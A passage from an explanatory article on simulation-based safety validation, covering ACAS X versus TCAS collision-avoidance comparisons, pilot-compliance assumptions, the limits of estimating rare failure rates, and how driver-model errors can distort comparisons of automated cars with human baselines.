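In aviation, for example, the developers of ACAS X compared it with an established system on the same simulated encounters. Lee and colleagues were part of the ACAS X validation team and received prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration. They reported their stress-test results to the developers to guide the design and help assess risk. ACAS X has since become an international standard, and the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published its performance requirements in 2018.

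The stress tests showed ways that near mid-air collisions could happen, such as when three aircraft receive conflicting messages. Separate simulations on large encounter sets estimated how often these events would happen with ACAS X and with TCAS.

These simulations supported a comparison with TCAS better than they supported an estimate of the collision rate per flight hour, because the reduction in risk varied much less between the sets than the rates did. The developers needed this comparison because aircraft already carried TCAS, and they had to show that its replacement was an improvement. They also had to consider unnecessary alerts, because a system that prevented a few more collisions by alerting constantly would have been a poor replacement. Lee and colleagues expected unnecessary alerts to increase greatly under TCAS as air traffic became denser.

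Even a comparison of two collision avoidance systems should include its assumptions about pilots. Suppose a near mid-air collision happens in 1% of encounters when pilots follow TCAS, in 0.8% when they follow ACAS X, and in 10% when they ignore whichever system they have. With perfect compliance, ACAS X reduces the risk by 20%. If pilots comply in only 38% of encounters, the rates are 6.58% with TCAS and 6.50% with ACAS X, a reduction of about 1%. ACAS X is still better, but it would be badly wrong to report that it will reduce the risk by 20% in service.

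### Can anyone validate an absolute rate?

A critic can argue that no agent model will ever be good enough to support an estimate of how often rare failures happen in service. A company can confirm a failure rate below one in a million only after about three million real encounters without a failure, and by then it no longer needs a simulated rate. Software updates make the problem worse, because encounters with an old version may be weak evidence about the new one.

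Li and colleagues are similarly pessimistic, but for a different reason. They argue that current testing cannot provide strong enough guarantees for essential properties of driving software, because the software can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. A perfect model of other drivers would not solve that problem.

The objection is strong for very low failure rates but weaker for high ones. About 3,000 independent real encounters without a failure can support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, without any agent model. That limit may help in deciding whether to continue a supervised trial, but it would be far too high for a car that encounters 1,000 cut-ins a year.

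Finding failures requires much less evidence. If a car doesn't respond to pedestrians waiting at the kerb, engineers can confirm the flaw by replaying the failure and checking that real pedestrians behave similarly. They can then correct it without knowing whether it would cause one collision in 10,000 crossings or one in a million. The frequency matters again if the correction has a drawback, such as frequent unnecessary braking.

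Comparing two systems also requires less accuracy from the agent model, provided the model is accurate for the behaviours on which the systems differ. This condition is usually easier to meet when comparing two versions of the same software than when comparing a car with a human driver. The draft global regulation calls for performance at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver", and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that nobody has defined how to measure this. The near-crash study by Olleja and colleagues shows the difficulty, since neither official reference driver braked much like real people.

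If a tester uses the same driver model for the surrounding traffic and the human baseline, an error in that model can distort the comparison in two ways. Suppose the simulated drivers react faster than real people. The surrounding traffic then avoids some collisions that the automated car would otherwise have, which makes the car look safer. The baseline driver also avoids more collisions, which makes the car look worse. These effects may partly cancel, but the tester can't assume so. Rerunning the comparison with slower reactions, first in the traffic and then in the baseline, would show how much the result depends on each.
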